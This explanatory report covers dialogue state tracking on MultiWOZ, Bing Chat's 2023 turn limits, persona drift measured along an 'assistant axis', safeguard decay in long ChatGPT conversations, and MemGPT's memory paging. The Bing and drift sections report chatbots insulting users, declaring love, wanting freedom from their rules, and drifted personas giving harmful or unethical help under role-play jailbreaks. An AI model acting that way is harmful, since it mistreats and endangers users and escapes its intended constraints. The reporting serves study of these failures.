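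The data for the second challenge had only eight slots. MultiWOZ, a 2018 dataset, covers several domains within one conversation. Wu, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Multi-Domain State Generator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, count 30 slots and more than 4,500 possible values in the five domains they used. MultiWOZ has 10,438 conversations, averaging about 14 turns each.

*MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) explains that pairs of crowd-workers produced the MultiWOZ conversations. One worker played a customer with an assigned goal, and the other played the system. After each customer message, the second worker updated the dialogue state in a tool that listed matching hotels or trains, then wrote a reply. The states these workers entered became the answer key for trackers.

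The main score is joint goal accuracy:

joint goal accuracy = user messages after which the whole state is correct ÷ all user messages

Joint goal accuracy is a harsh measure. In the Cambridge booking, a tracker whose only mistake is missing "the same area" has the wrong state after four of the six messages, so it scores 33%. Slot accuracy, which scores each slot separately, is much more lenient. With MultiWOZ's 30 slots, the six messages make 180 slot checks, and the same tracker gets 176 of them right, or 98%. A tracker that recorded nothing would score 76%, since most slots are empty most of the time. Average goal accuracy counts only the slots in use, but *Beyond More Context* (2025) describes it as often saturated and focuses on joint goal accuracy.

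Joint goal accuracy is rightly strict, because one wrong value is enough to spoil a booking. But it doesn't distinguish a tracker that misses one detail early on from one that gets almost everything wrong.

### TRADE: copying values from the transcript

Many earlier neural trackers chose each value from a fixed list, so they couldn't record a restaurant that wasn't on it. Developers often can't get a complete list because someone else owns the database. Wu and colleagues built TRADE (transferable dialogue state generator), which writes values word by word and can copy them from the transcript.

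A neural network first reads the recent conversation and turns each word into a list of numbers. A second network then goes through all 30 slots, starting each time from the names of the domain and the slot, such as "restaurant" and "area". For each slot, a component called the slot gate decides whether the user has given a value, has given none or doesn't care. If there is a value, TRADE generates its words from two sets of probabilities. One covers the words in the model's vocabulary. The other covers the words of the conversation, weighted by attention. A learned number g between 0 and 1 mixes them:

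P(word) = g × P_vocabulary(word) + (1 − g) × P_conversation(word)

Suppose that for the restaurant's area, g is 0.2, and "north" has a probability of 0.5 from the vocabulary and 0.9 from attention to the first message. Its combined probability is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the word were a restaurant name missing from the vocabulary, the first term would be zero, but copying would still give it a probability of 0.72. The same mechanism lets TRADE fill the restaurant's area from a message about the hotel.

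TRADE reached a joint goal accuracy of 48.62% on MultiWOZ, compared with 36.27% for the best of four earlier trackers. Its slot accuracy was 96.92%. If errors at that rate were independent across the 30 slots, joint accuracy would be only about 39%, so TRADE's errors must tend to occur together in the same states.

TRADE rebuilds every slot from the conversation at each turn instead of updating its previous form. It can therefore recover a value it missed earlier, but it also has to find every value again as the text grows. *Modeling Long Context for Task-Oriented Dialogue State Generation* (2020) found that TRADE's joint accuracy fell below 22% on conversations longer than 200 tokens, which made up about 27% of the test cases. The longest conversation in the dataset had 880 tokens, a tiny fraction of a modern context window.

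### Errors in the answer key

Some of the trackers' apparent mistakes were labelling errors by the crud-workers, who had to label the state while also playing a part in the conversation. *Annotation Inconsistency and Entity Bias in MultiWOZ* (2021) describes the problems that version 2.1 of the dataset tried to fix, including values that workers entered several turns late, forgot or assigned to the wrong slot. Version 2.1 corrected labels in about 40% of turns. *MultiWOZ 2.3* (2020) added labels for phrases that refer to something mentioned earlier, like "the same area".

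Many errors remained. For version 2.4, Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) spent a month checking the 2,000 conversations in the validation and test sets by hand. They changed labels in 41% of the turns and 66% of the conversations. In one example, a user wants a train after 10:00, but the label is 10:15. In another, a user asks for a hotel for six people, but the number appears in the label only a turn later. They also removed labels for things that only the system had mentioned, such as the location of a museum it had suggested.

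Ye and colleagues then tested eight trackers on both versions. They left the training labels unchanged, so the gains came from the corrected evaluation labels.

| Tracker | Joint goal accuracy, version 2.1 | Joint goal accuracy, version 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| STAR | 56.36% | 73.62% |
| TripPy | 55.18% | 64.75% |
| SAVN | 54.86% | 60.55% |
| SimpleTOD | 51.75% | 57.18% |
| SOM-DST | 51.24% | 66.78% |
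| SUMBT | 49.01% | 61.86% |
| PIN | 48.40% | 58.92% |
| TRADE | 45.60% | 55.05% |

The correction removed about 40% of the apparent errors made by STAR, the best tracker, and moved SOM-DST from fifth place to second. Small differences between trackers on the older versions therefore mean little.

Checking can't make the labels perfect, because some requests are ambiguous. When a user writes that the hotel "does not need to have internet though", the right value could be "no" or "doesn't care". A user who asks for "a hotel" with four stars may also be happy with a guest house, and Ye and colleagues sometimes disagreed about the accommodation type slot with the students who reviewed their corrections.

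### Language models as trackers

Heck, Lubis and colleagues found in *ChatGPT for Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracking* (2023) that ChatGPT was the best tracker so far among those not trained on the task, but they doubted that such general models could replace specialised trackers. A language model can also fill in the form by writing a function call, the format models use to operate other software, with the slots as the function's inputs. *Large Language Models as Zero-shot Dialogue State Tracker through Function Calling* (2024) reports that this method raised ChatGPT's average joint goal accuracy 5.6% above the previous best. After some fine-tuning (further training on examples), an open model with 13 billion parameters came close to ChatGPT.

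More recent scores depend heavily on the test. In *Beyond Single-User Dialogue*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave models only a description of the task and the slots, and scored each domain of MultiWOZ 2.1 separately. Averaged over the five domains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62%, GPT-4o 58% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 35%. When the researchers added remarks from a second customer that didn't change the request, all three scores fell by two to four percentage points.

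Zhu, Suresh and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026), in *GEM*, obtained much lower scores for prompted models on version 2.2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 32.5% without examples and 38.4% with examples in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B went from 10.3% to 37.1% when it also reasoned step by step. They then trained two small networks to identify which slots each message concerned, and used the language model to fill in the values. This combination reached 65.2%.

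The prompted models thus seem to have most trouble working out which slots belong in the record. Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues (2025), in *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking*, saw the same pattern in a small open model, OLMo-7B. The model found 78% of the values when it was given the slot names, but only 53% when it had to name the slots as well.

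Trained trackers also have the advantage of learning the dataset's labelling habits, including its mistakes, from thousands of conversations. A prompted model cannot determine, for instance, whether the location of a museum that the system suggested counts as part of the user's goal. Part of the gap on MultiWOZ 2.2 therefore probably reflects labelling conventions rather than understanding. The models tested are also well behind those of late 2026.

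### A separate record or the whole transcript

A language model with the whole transcript in its window can write a search query without filling in a form first. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the full history always contains all the information the model needs, but that the model must keep finding the relevant facts in a growing amount of text.

In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) examined how well eight open models keep track of a user's request by training simple classifiers on the models' internal activations. Just before a model wrote its query, the classifiers could largely tell which slots were in use. The exact values were much easier to read at the point where the user had stated them than just before the query. After the user changed their mind, the old value could still affect the query.

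The model often had the information it needed but didn't use it. Qwen-7B omitted a required condition from its queries 687 times. In 197 of these cases, the classifier found the slot active and the model didn't favour a wrong value. When the researchers added only the slot's name to the query and let the model continue, it supplied the right value in 93% of those cases.

Dokme and Heck then compared methods for helping five of the models handle bookings with a simulated customer. Each model attempted 1,000 tasks with each method.

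| Method | Tasks completed | Queries exactly right | Correct queries left intact | Extra tracker calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model acts on the transcript | 27.2% | 31.8% | 100% | 0 |
| Model writes out the full state first | 32.8% | 35.3% | 50.3% | 5 |
| The same, with ten examples | 36.3% | 39.3% | 52.3% | 5 |
| Separate trained tracker writes the state | 37.2% | 54.9% | 65.4% | 5 |
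| Small corrector edits the model's query | 37.1% | 62.1% | 96.5% | 0 |
| Researchers supply the correct state | 42.3% | 98.3% | – | 0 |

These results support keeping an explicit record, since every method that used one completed more tasks than the model alone. But having a model rewrite the whole record introduces new errors. When the models wrote out the state first, they got wrong about half of the queries they would otherwise have got right.

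The corrector avoids most of this damage by making few changes. It uses the model's internal numbers to estimate how likely each slot is to be in use, adds or removes a condition only when that probability crosses a threshold, and takes the value from the user's latest explicit statement. It completed as many tasks as the trained tracker without an extra call. Even with the correct state, the models failed more than half of the tasks, so tracking was only part of the problem.

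Most of the models in the comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may need less help. In a test of choosing between an old and a new value, Qwen-7B got 3% of the paired cases right and Llama-70B got 72%.

A form can also record only what its designers foresaw. MultiWOZ has a slot for the hotel's price range but none for "show me the price before you book anything", so a tracker could fill in all 30 slots correctly and still lose this condition. Ye and colleagues concede that turning free language into slots and values inevitably loses some information. If the system also keeps the transcript, the model can still find the condition there.

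Newer systems for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, try to record more kinds of information. *FlowState* (2026) describes ZipAct, whose record has separate sections for the goal, the state of the world and the constraints, so the record can hold a user's standing instructions. The model acts on this record instead of the full history. *SKILL.state* (2026) also keeps a structured state and discards the conversation, whereas traditional trackers work alongside the full transcript. Discarding the conversation keeps the input short however long the task lasts, but if the price condition is never recorded, the model can't go back to the transcript to find it.

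## Bing Chat's turn limit: long conversations that change a chatbot's behaviour

A long conversation can change a chatbot's tone, the character it presents and the rules it follows. A well-known example is Bing Chat, which Microsoft added to its search engine in February 2023. Within days it had insulted one tester and declared its love to another, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

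### What testers saw

Microsoft first offered the chatbot to people on a waiting list and did not limit how long they could talk to it. Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, spent two hours with it on 14 February. According to his column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, the chatbot behaved normally at first, giving its name as Bing and politely declining to reveal its internal code name. Roose then brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the psyche that people hide, and pressed the chatbot about its dark desires. It wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free. After about an hour, it wrote that its name was really Sydney and that it was in love with him, and it kept returning to this when he tried to change the subject. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave ordinary advice with links, then went back to asking whether he liked it.

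*Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*, an Associated Press story carried by NBC DFW, describes a conversation in which one of the agency's reporters asked the chatbot about news coverage of its mistakes. The chatbot denied the mistakes, became more hostile as the reporter asked for explanations, and eventually compared the reporter to Hitler.

Microsoft reported on 15 February 2023, in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, that replies could become repetitive or depart from the intended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. It suggested that this happened because very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and because the model sometimes mirrors the tone of the user's questions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the chatbot had declared its love,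 but that the length and range of the conversation may have contributed.

Conversation length can't be the whole explanation. The Associated Press got defensive replies after only a few questions about past mistakes, and Roose acknowledges that he deliberately tested the chatbot's limits.

### The cap and how Microsoft raised it

On 17 February, Microsoft limited Bing Chat users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn (*The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, 2023). After five turns, the chatbot prompted the user to start a new topic, and the user clicked a broom icon to clear the conversation.

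Microsoft said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But Prakash (2023), in *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing*, reports that, according to a spokesperson, 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. The other 10% therefore had at least seven exchanges, so the cap on conversation length would have cut them all short. The daily limit is harder to explain by the chatbot getting confused in long conversations, because each new conversation starts with an empty transcript.

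Many testers wanted longer conversations back. Four days later, in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* (2023), Microsoft raised the limits slightly and wrote that its internal testing would not typically have found such long and intricate sessions. It also added a turn counter because users could not easily tell when a conversation was about to end. Windows Central reported later increases in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* and *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, as did gHacks in *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day*.

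| Date in 2023 | Exchanges per conversation | Exchanges per day |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, early February | No limit | No limit |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| Late February | 6 | 100 |
| March | 10 | 120 |
| March | 15 | 150 |
| Late March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Late in February, Microsoft also began tagging the different parts of the model's input, such as the user's messages, the chatbot's replies and the search results. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, said that the tags let the model tell these parts apart and that the company needed them before it could raise the cap, according to gHacks' *Bing Chat AI's new tagging system improves interactions significantly* (2023). Before the tags were added, the model had sometimes confused what the user had said with what it had said itself. Some of the odd behaviour may therefore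 have come from the format of the transcript, which gets harder to follow as the conversation grows.

By September, the cap of 30 had little effect on ordinary users. "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously," Parakhin wrote in a post that Search Engine Roundtable quotes. He described the cap as mostly a way to slow down bots and remind users to start a new conversation when the topic changes.

### Why a long transcript might change the replies

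The model continues a transcript that includes its own earlier replies. Once that transcript contains several messages from a lovesick character called Sydney, another such message is a likely continuation. Roose suspected something similar, that his questions about dark fantasies had made strange replies more likely.

Meanwhile, the chatbot's opening instructions become a smaller part of the growing text. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), for each reply the model received Bing's instructions, which Microsoft called the metaprompt, along with the recent conversation history, the new message and the top search results. So Bing's instructions stayed in the window, unlike the price condition in the truncated Leeds conversation.

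Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, and each exchange takes 500 tokens, 400 of them for the reply. Leaving out search results, the model's input then changes like this:

| User message number | Input in tokens | Share taken by the instructions | Share taken by the chatbot's earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 91% | 0% |
| 5 | 3,100 | 32% | 52% |
| 15 | 8,100 | 12% | 69% |
| 30 | 15,600 | 6% | 74% |

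Attention can in principle give a short instruction a lot of weight, even when it makes up a small share of the text. Still, there is some evidence that its influence fades. Li and others gave models a character to play in their opening instructions, found that the models strayed from it within a few turns, and put this down to falling attention to those instructions.

The Bing episode alone can't establish why the chatbot's behaviour changed. The rake request fits the account fairly well, since the chatbot answered it normally and then returned to its declarations of love, which were still in the transcript. The Associated Press's conversation fits less well because it was short. Microsoft also introduced the tags, revised the instructions and adjusted the cap within a few weeks, so nobody outside the company can tell which change helped most. Separating the causes takes controlled experiments,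 such as editing a model's earlier replies and comparing what it writes next.

### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift inside Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three models with downloadable weights. They used the models' activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token.

They first had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. With five differently worded instructions per role, this made 1,200 replies for each. Another model judged whether the replies fitted the role, and the researchers averaged the activations of those that did. They did the same for replies in which the model behaved as usual. The assistant axis is the difference between the two averages:

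v = average activation as the default assistant − average activation over all roles

A reply's position on this axis is the dot product of v and the reply's average activation. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant character, and a low value means it is closer to another character. The axis nearly matched the direction in which the roles differed most from one another.

To check that the axis affects behaviour, the researchers added multiples of v to the activations while the models wrote. Qwen normally names its developer, Alibaba, when asked about its origins, even if told to act as an economist. When the researchers shifted its activations away from the assistant end, it wrote that it was born in São Paulo. Larger shifts made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

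The researchers then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when helping with coding and writing, but drifted well away from it when a user worked through emotional problems, as in therapy, or questioned the model about its own nature. This pattern appeared with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

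The tested models had no opening instructions in these conversations. Their default character came entirely from training, so the fading influence of instructions can't explain the drift.

The researchers also analysed about 15,000 user messages for each model. The content of the latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. So the position of a reply depended more on the latest message than on the model's previous position. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the models in character. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests to write in a particular voice moved them away from it.

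Drift could also reverse. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and Qwen gave unethical advice. After several ordinary questions about trading, its activations returned to the usual range. In half of the reruns, it then refused to help with a fake passport.

These results make length alone an unlikely cause. A long conversation gives a user more time to reach the subjects that change the model's behaviour, and each message depends on earlier ones. When a simulated user confides more after every sympathetic reply, the model moves further from its usual character, partly because of its own replies. The measurements are therefore compatible with the idea that earlier replies matter, but they don't isolate that effect.

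Drift matters because models playing characters other than the assistant are more likely to agree to harmful requests. The researchers gave each model a role in a first exchange, then asked it a harmful question. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second reply was harmful, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. The role also made a difference, as a demon gave harmful answers more often than an angel, though both are about equally far from the assistant.

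### Limiting the drift

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with a method they call activation capping. It sets a minimum position on the axis, written τ, and corrects the activation h whenever it falls below:

h_new = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length one and τ is 5. If h · v is 8, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. If h · v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 × v and raises the position to 5. The researchers set τ close to the default assistant's average position and applied the correction in neighbouring layers, 8 of 64 in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama.

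Capping cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to play a character likely to comply with a harmful request. It did not lower the models' overall scores on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The summary on Anthropic's website gives the reduction as roughly 50%. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time, so a quarter or more of them would still work with it.

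The evidence for long conversations comes from a few case studies, in which researchers replayed the same user messages with and without capping. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama. The original replies became romantic and missed signs of suicidal thoughts, while the capped replies recognised them and encouraged contact with other people. In another, a user came to believe that they were discovering a new kind of mind in Qwen. The original replies agreed enthusiastically, and the capped ones were more cautious. The later user messages were written in response to the original replies, so real users might have reacted differently to the capped ones.

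The tested models are also smaller and older than the ones most people use, and the researchers turned off Qwen's written reasoning. They call for repeating the experiment with human users.

### Safeguards in long ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, after several people had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many messages. Truncation can't explain this, because the rule comes from training and remains in the model's weights.

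*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes a new set of long test conversations, which OpenAI based on real situations and selected because the model was likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations. On a broader set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the updated GPT-5 gave a suitable response in 91% of cases, up from 77% for the mid-August version. The two sets contain different conversations, so the higher figure for the long ones doesn't show that length no longer matters.

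Because OpenAI chose hard cases, failures should be rarer in normal use. But even rare failures matter in conversations about suicide. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) presented an update that uses "safety summaries" of relevant context for cases in which risk emerges only gradually. According to NeuronFeed's summary of the announcement, safe responses within long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%, so the figure doesn't show how often responses in long conversations are still unsafe.

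### Comparing the remedies

A hard cap works even if nobody knows why the model drifts, but it interrupts everyone with a long task. A user who reaches the limit while planning the dinner in Leeds has to start again, because clearing the transcript removes useful information along with the odd replies. Ending a conversation abruptly could also harm someone in distress. A cap of five exchanges may still be too high to prevent defensive replies like those the Associated Press received after a handful of questions.

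A suggestion to stop or start a new chat leaves the choice with the user. ChatGPT, for example, shows reminders to take a break during very long sessions. Such suggestions are easy to ignore, and the people most absorbed in a conversation are probably the most likely to do so. Parakhin said that Bing could detect a change of topic automatically, but that this would require an extra call to the model and slow down the replies.

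Developers can also insert reminders in the transcript, such as by repeating an instruction next to the latest message. The radio host's repetition in Walker's corpus was similar, in that it made an earlier fact available to the caller again. Lu and colleagues didn't test reminders, but the strong effect of the latest message suggests that position matters. A reminder at the end of the transcript takes little computing time because it leaves the key-value cache for the earlier text intact. The greater drawback is that a warning meant for rare conversations could make the chatbot overcautious in ordinary ones. OpenAI's safety summaries had no meaningful effect on the quality of ordinary conversations, according to NeuronFeed. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a wrong summary could lead the chatbot to treat a user as being at risk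 when they aren't.

Unlike a turn limit, further training on long conversations doesn't interrupt users. But it works best for the kinds of conversation that developers think to include, and Microsoft's internal tests had missed the long sessions that caused Bing Chat's problems. OpenAI also passes some sensitive conversations to other models, and in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* it announced that it would send them to models that reason before they answer. Users then get a model they didn't choose, which may be slower.

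Activation capping lets the conversation continue without any visible change. Only someone who runs the model can apply it, and Lu and colleagues say that using it in real products is still an open problem. It might also make creative writing blander, since requests for a particular voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant end. None of the four tests measured how well capped models write fiction.

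## MemGPT: a chatbot that moves text in and out of its window

MemGPT, a system that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley presented in October 2023, gives a language model functions for saving text outside its context window and fetching it back. This lets conversations continue indefinitely, whereas Microsoft's turn limit ended them before they grew long. Chatbots of a few years earlier lost any text that no longer fit in the window.

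### Chatbots with 128 tokens of history

BlenderBot, which Facebook released in 2020, received at most the last 128 tokens of a conversation, and Google's Meena had the same limit. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, report that BlenderBot's replies averaged 21 tokens and its human partners' messages 16, so the window held between three and four exchanges. Their tests hardly exposed this limit, because most of the conversations were short and shallow. Raters who compared BlenderBot's chats with chats between two people found BlenderBot's more engaging 49% of the time.

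The chatbot sometimes seemed forgetful. A user could mention a dog, and the chatbot would later ask what pets the user had. Roller and colleagues point out that this could happen while the message about the dog was still in the window. In such cases the model had failed to infer that the question was pointless, so a longer window wouldn't have helped.

*Beyond Goldfish Memory* (Xu, Szlam and Weston, 2021) introduced Multi-Session Chat, a dataset for studying longer conversations. Crowdworkers played characters who chatted in up to five sessions, with imagined gaps of hours or days between them. The full conversations averaged about 1,600 tokens, more than twelve times BlenderBot's limit.

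The researchers trained versions of BlenderBot on this data. Some kept a store of summaries. After each message, one model added a summary of anything new worth remembering, if there was anything. Before each reply, a search program picked the stored summaries that best matched the current conversation, and a second model received them with the recent messages. Crowdworkers then chatted with each version as if in a fifth session.

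| Version | Rating out of 5 | Replies that referred to the partner's earlier topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original BlenderBot, 128 tokens | 3.14 | 14.5% |
| Trained on the new data, 128 tokens | 3.29 | 21.8% |
| Trained on the new data, 1,024 tokens | 3.47 | 22.5% |
| Trained on the new data, stored summaries | 3.62 to 3.68 | 26.4% to 33.8% |

Part of the improvement came from the training data, since the second version had no more memory than the first. The summaries improved on a longer window by 0.15 to 0.21 points, and the researchers tested statistical significance only against the original BlenderBot. Still, people seem to like a chatbot that remembers what they talked about.

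### How MemGPT divides the window

In this design a search runs before every reply, whether or not the reply needs one. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) instead lets the model decide when to search. Its design is based on how operating systems manage memory. When programs need more memory than a computer has, the operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, to the disk and brings them back when a program needs them. In MemGPT, the context window corresponds to main memory and databases to the disk.

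The model's input has three parts, in this order:

- The system instructions never change. They explain the memory system and describe the functions that the model can use.
- The working context is a block of fixed size for important facts, such as the user's preferences. Only the model can edit it, by calling a function.
- The queue contains the recent messages, along with system notices, function calls and their results. It works on the principle of first in, first out, and its first entry is a summary of the messages that have already left.

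Two databases hold text outside the window. Recall storage automatically receives every message. Archival storage holds longer texts and anything else the model saves there.

The model can access the two databases only through function calls, which it writes as text. A program checks each call, runs it and adds the result or any error message to the queue. The model can attach a flag to a call so that the program runs the model again immediately instead of waiting for the user. This lets the model search, read the results and search again before it answers. Long results arrive a page at a time so that they don't overfill the window.

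When the input exceeds a set share of the window, for example 70%, MemGPT adds a warning to the queue, and the model can save what it considers important. When the window is full, MemGPT removes the oldest messages, for example half a window's worth, and a model writes a new summary:

new summary = summarise(old summary + removed messages)

This is a recursive summary, because each version builds on the previous one. A detail from the first message lasts only if every rewriting keeps it. If each rewriting kept it with probability 0.8, it would survive four rewritings with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The original message stays in recall storage.

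### One fact leaves the window and comes back

Suppose MemGPT handles the dinner in Leeds with a window of 8,000 tokens, close to the 8,192 of the GPT-4 version that Packer and colleagues used. The instructions take 1,500 tokens and the working context 400. Each exchange takes 500, including 100 for the user's message. The first exchange contains the request, the price condition and the chatbot's list of three restaurants. By the third, the user has settled on the Lebanese restaurant on Saturday for five people. The next nine exchanges are about parking, trains and a hotel.

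The ninth message takes the input past 70%, or 5,600 tokens. After the warning, the model saves a note in the working context: "Lebanese restaurant, Leeds, Saturday, 5 people, 1 vegan". The warning and the function call together take 100 tokens. In the thirteenth message, the user asks, "What was that Thai place called?"

| Moment | Working context | Queue | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| After exchange 1 | Empty | Exchange 1 | 2,400 |
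| Message 9 arrives | Empty | Exchanges 1–8, message 9 | 6,000 |
| Model saves the note | Dinner note | Exchanges 1–8, message 9, warning, call | 6,100 |
| Message 13 arrives | Dinner note | Exchanges 1–12, warning, call, message 13 | 8,100 |
| MemGPT removes exchanges 1–8 | Dinner note | Summary, exchanges 9–12, warning, call, message 13 | 4,300 |
| Model searches recall storage | Dinner note | As above, plus the search call and the chatbot's list from exchange 1 | 4,800 |

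The 200-token summary mentions a dinner in Leeds but not the Thai restaurant, so the model calls the search function with the words "Thai restaurant". The program puts the old list at the end of the queue, and the model reads the name there and answers.

If the user now writes "Good, book the Lebanese one", the system can still fail, because neither the note nor the summary mentions the price condition. The condition is in recall storage, but the model has no reason to look for it. MemGPT differs from an operating system here. When a program asks for data that isn't in main memory, the hardware detects this and triggers a page fault, which makes the operating system fetch the data. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026) equates a page fault with a model asking again for content that the system has removed, but a model can do that only if it suspects that something is missing.

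The arrangement also takes extra computing time. The working context comes before the queue, so each edit to the working context invalidates the key-value cache for every message in the queue.

### The conversational tests

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT on Multi-Session Chat. In their main test, deep memory retrieval, a language model wrote one question per conversation that only someone who remembered the earlier sessions could answer, such as where two friends had lunch after surfing. Another model judged whether each answer agreed with the correct one. MemGPT could search the full history, while the same models without MemGPT received only a summary of the five earlier sessions.

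| Model | Correct with a summary only | Correct with MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4 | 32.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3% | 93.4% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained less, and in the paper's tests on documents the researchers attributed its poor results to its limited skill at calling functions. The instructions also favoured MemGPT, because they told it to give its best guess but told the comparison models to reply "NO ANSWER" if they lacked information. The judge was told to be generous and accept any answer that touched on the same topic as the correct one, which rewards guessing. These instructions probably widened the 58-point gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

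In the other conversational test, MemGPT wrote the opening message of a new session, and the researchers measured how similar it was to a list of facts about the character. With GPT-4, MemGPT scored 0.868, compared with 0.800 for openers written by people. Its openers were longer and mentioned more of the facts, which raises this kind of score. The researchers did not ask people which openers they preferred, although Xu and colleagues had asked that about whole conversations.

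### Reading the whole conversation instead

The five sessions of a test conversation contain about 60 short messages, or around 1,600 tokens. They would have fitted several times over into the window of every model that Packer and colleagues tested, even GPT-4's, so the comparison models could have read the whole conversation.

Developers of a competing memory product later put the whole conversation in the window of a slightly newer version of GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 94.4% of the questions correctly, one percentage point more than MemGPT had. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, reached 98.0%. Given only one summary per session, GPT-4 Turbo still got 78.6%, so the summaries in the original comparison were unusually poor. The test therefore shows that a model can find a detail by searching, but it doesn't show that searching is necessary.

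Researchers moved on to longer conversations, and LoCoMo, a test with ten conversations of 300 or more messages, became a common choice. Zep, which sells a memory system, objected that these conversations average only 16,000 to 26,000 tokens and that a rival's product had scored below a model that read them whole. Zep has a commercial interest in this criticism, but later work supports it. *Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini reading the complete history recalled facts better than a system that extracts and stores them.

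Whether memory systems beat reading the whole history depends on its length. In the *SAG-Mem-1.0 Technical Report* (2026), reading the whole history beat all but one of the memory systems on LoCoMo. On LongMemEval, whose histories are several times as long, even a simplified version of the report's own system did far better than reading everything. Memory systems were also better at declining to answer trick questions, perhaps because they give the model less text to build a wrong answer from. With a stronger model, the report's full system had only a small lead over reading everything on LoCoMo. A memory system tuned to the weaknesses of one generation of models may therefore lose its advantage with the next.

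### How the model knows when to search

A million-token window removes the need for MemGPT in most conversations, but Belcak and colleagues found that long windows are expensive. To test whether models can do without them, they stored long documents as files and let models read selected parts with ordinary command-line tools. Compared with reading the entire input, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by between −0.4 and +40 percentage points across seven benchmarks, and GPT 5.6 Sol's by between +1.0 and +30.9.

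Belcak and colleagues suggest treating a conversation's history in the same way. Their example is an agent that tosses a coin many times and later has to report one particular outcome. No summary of limited length can preserve every outcome, but the agent can look up the toss if the system keeps each message in a file. This is MemGPT's recall storage with simpler tools. Letta had already asked, in *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025), whether a file system is all an agent's memory needs.

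An agent that has to report a toss knows what to look up, but it may not notice that the price condition is missing. In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations*, Liu (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty could reveal such a gap. Liu planted a fact in each of four conversations, such as the user's peanut allergy. GPT-4o mini then replied once with the full text and once with a summary that omitted the fact. Liu measured the average negative log-probability of the tokens in each reply, which is lower when the model is more confident. In two of the four cases, including the allergy, the model was more confident without the fact. It recommended restaurants cautiously when it knew about the allergy and without hesitation when it didn't. Four conversations are very few, but a plausible explanation is that a model that has never seen a condition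 has nothing to be unsure about.

Liu's system replaces each removed block of messages with a bookmark that stays in the window. The bookmark is a few keywords, such as "allergy, peanut, budget", and the model can call a function to get the block back. On LoCoMo, GPT-4o mini's answers scored 2.18 on a scale from 1 to 5 with bookmarks, 1.90 with a search function like MemGPT's, and 2.02 when the model read the conversation cut to 60 messages. All the scores are low, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. In separate simulations, the model requested a block 96% of the time when it needed one, but chose the right block only 57% of the time when the bookmarks were too similar.

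The bookmarks also depend on how the program picks keywords. Liu's program picks capitalised words, numbers and dates, so from the first exchange of the Leeds conversation it would probably take "Leeds", "Friday" and the cuisines, and leave out the request to see the price.

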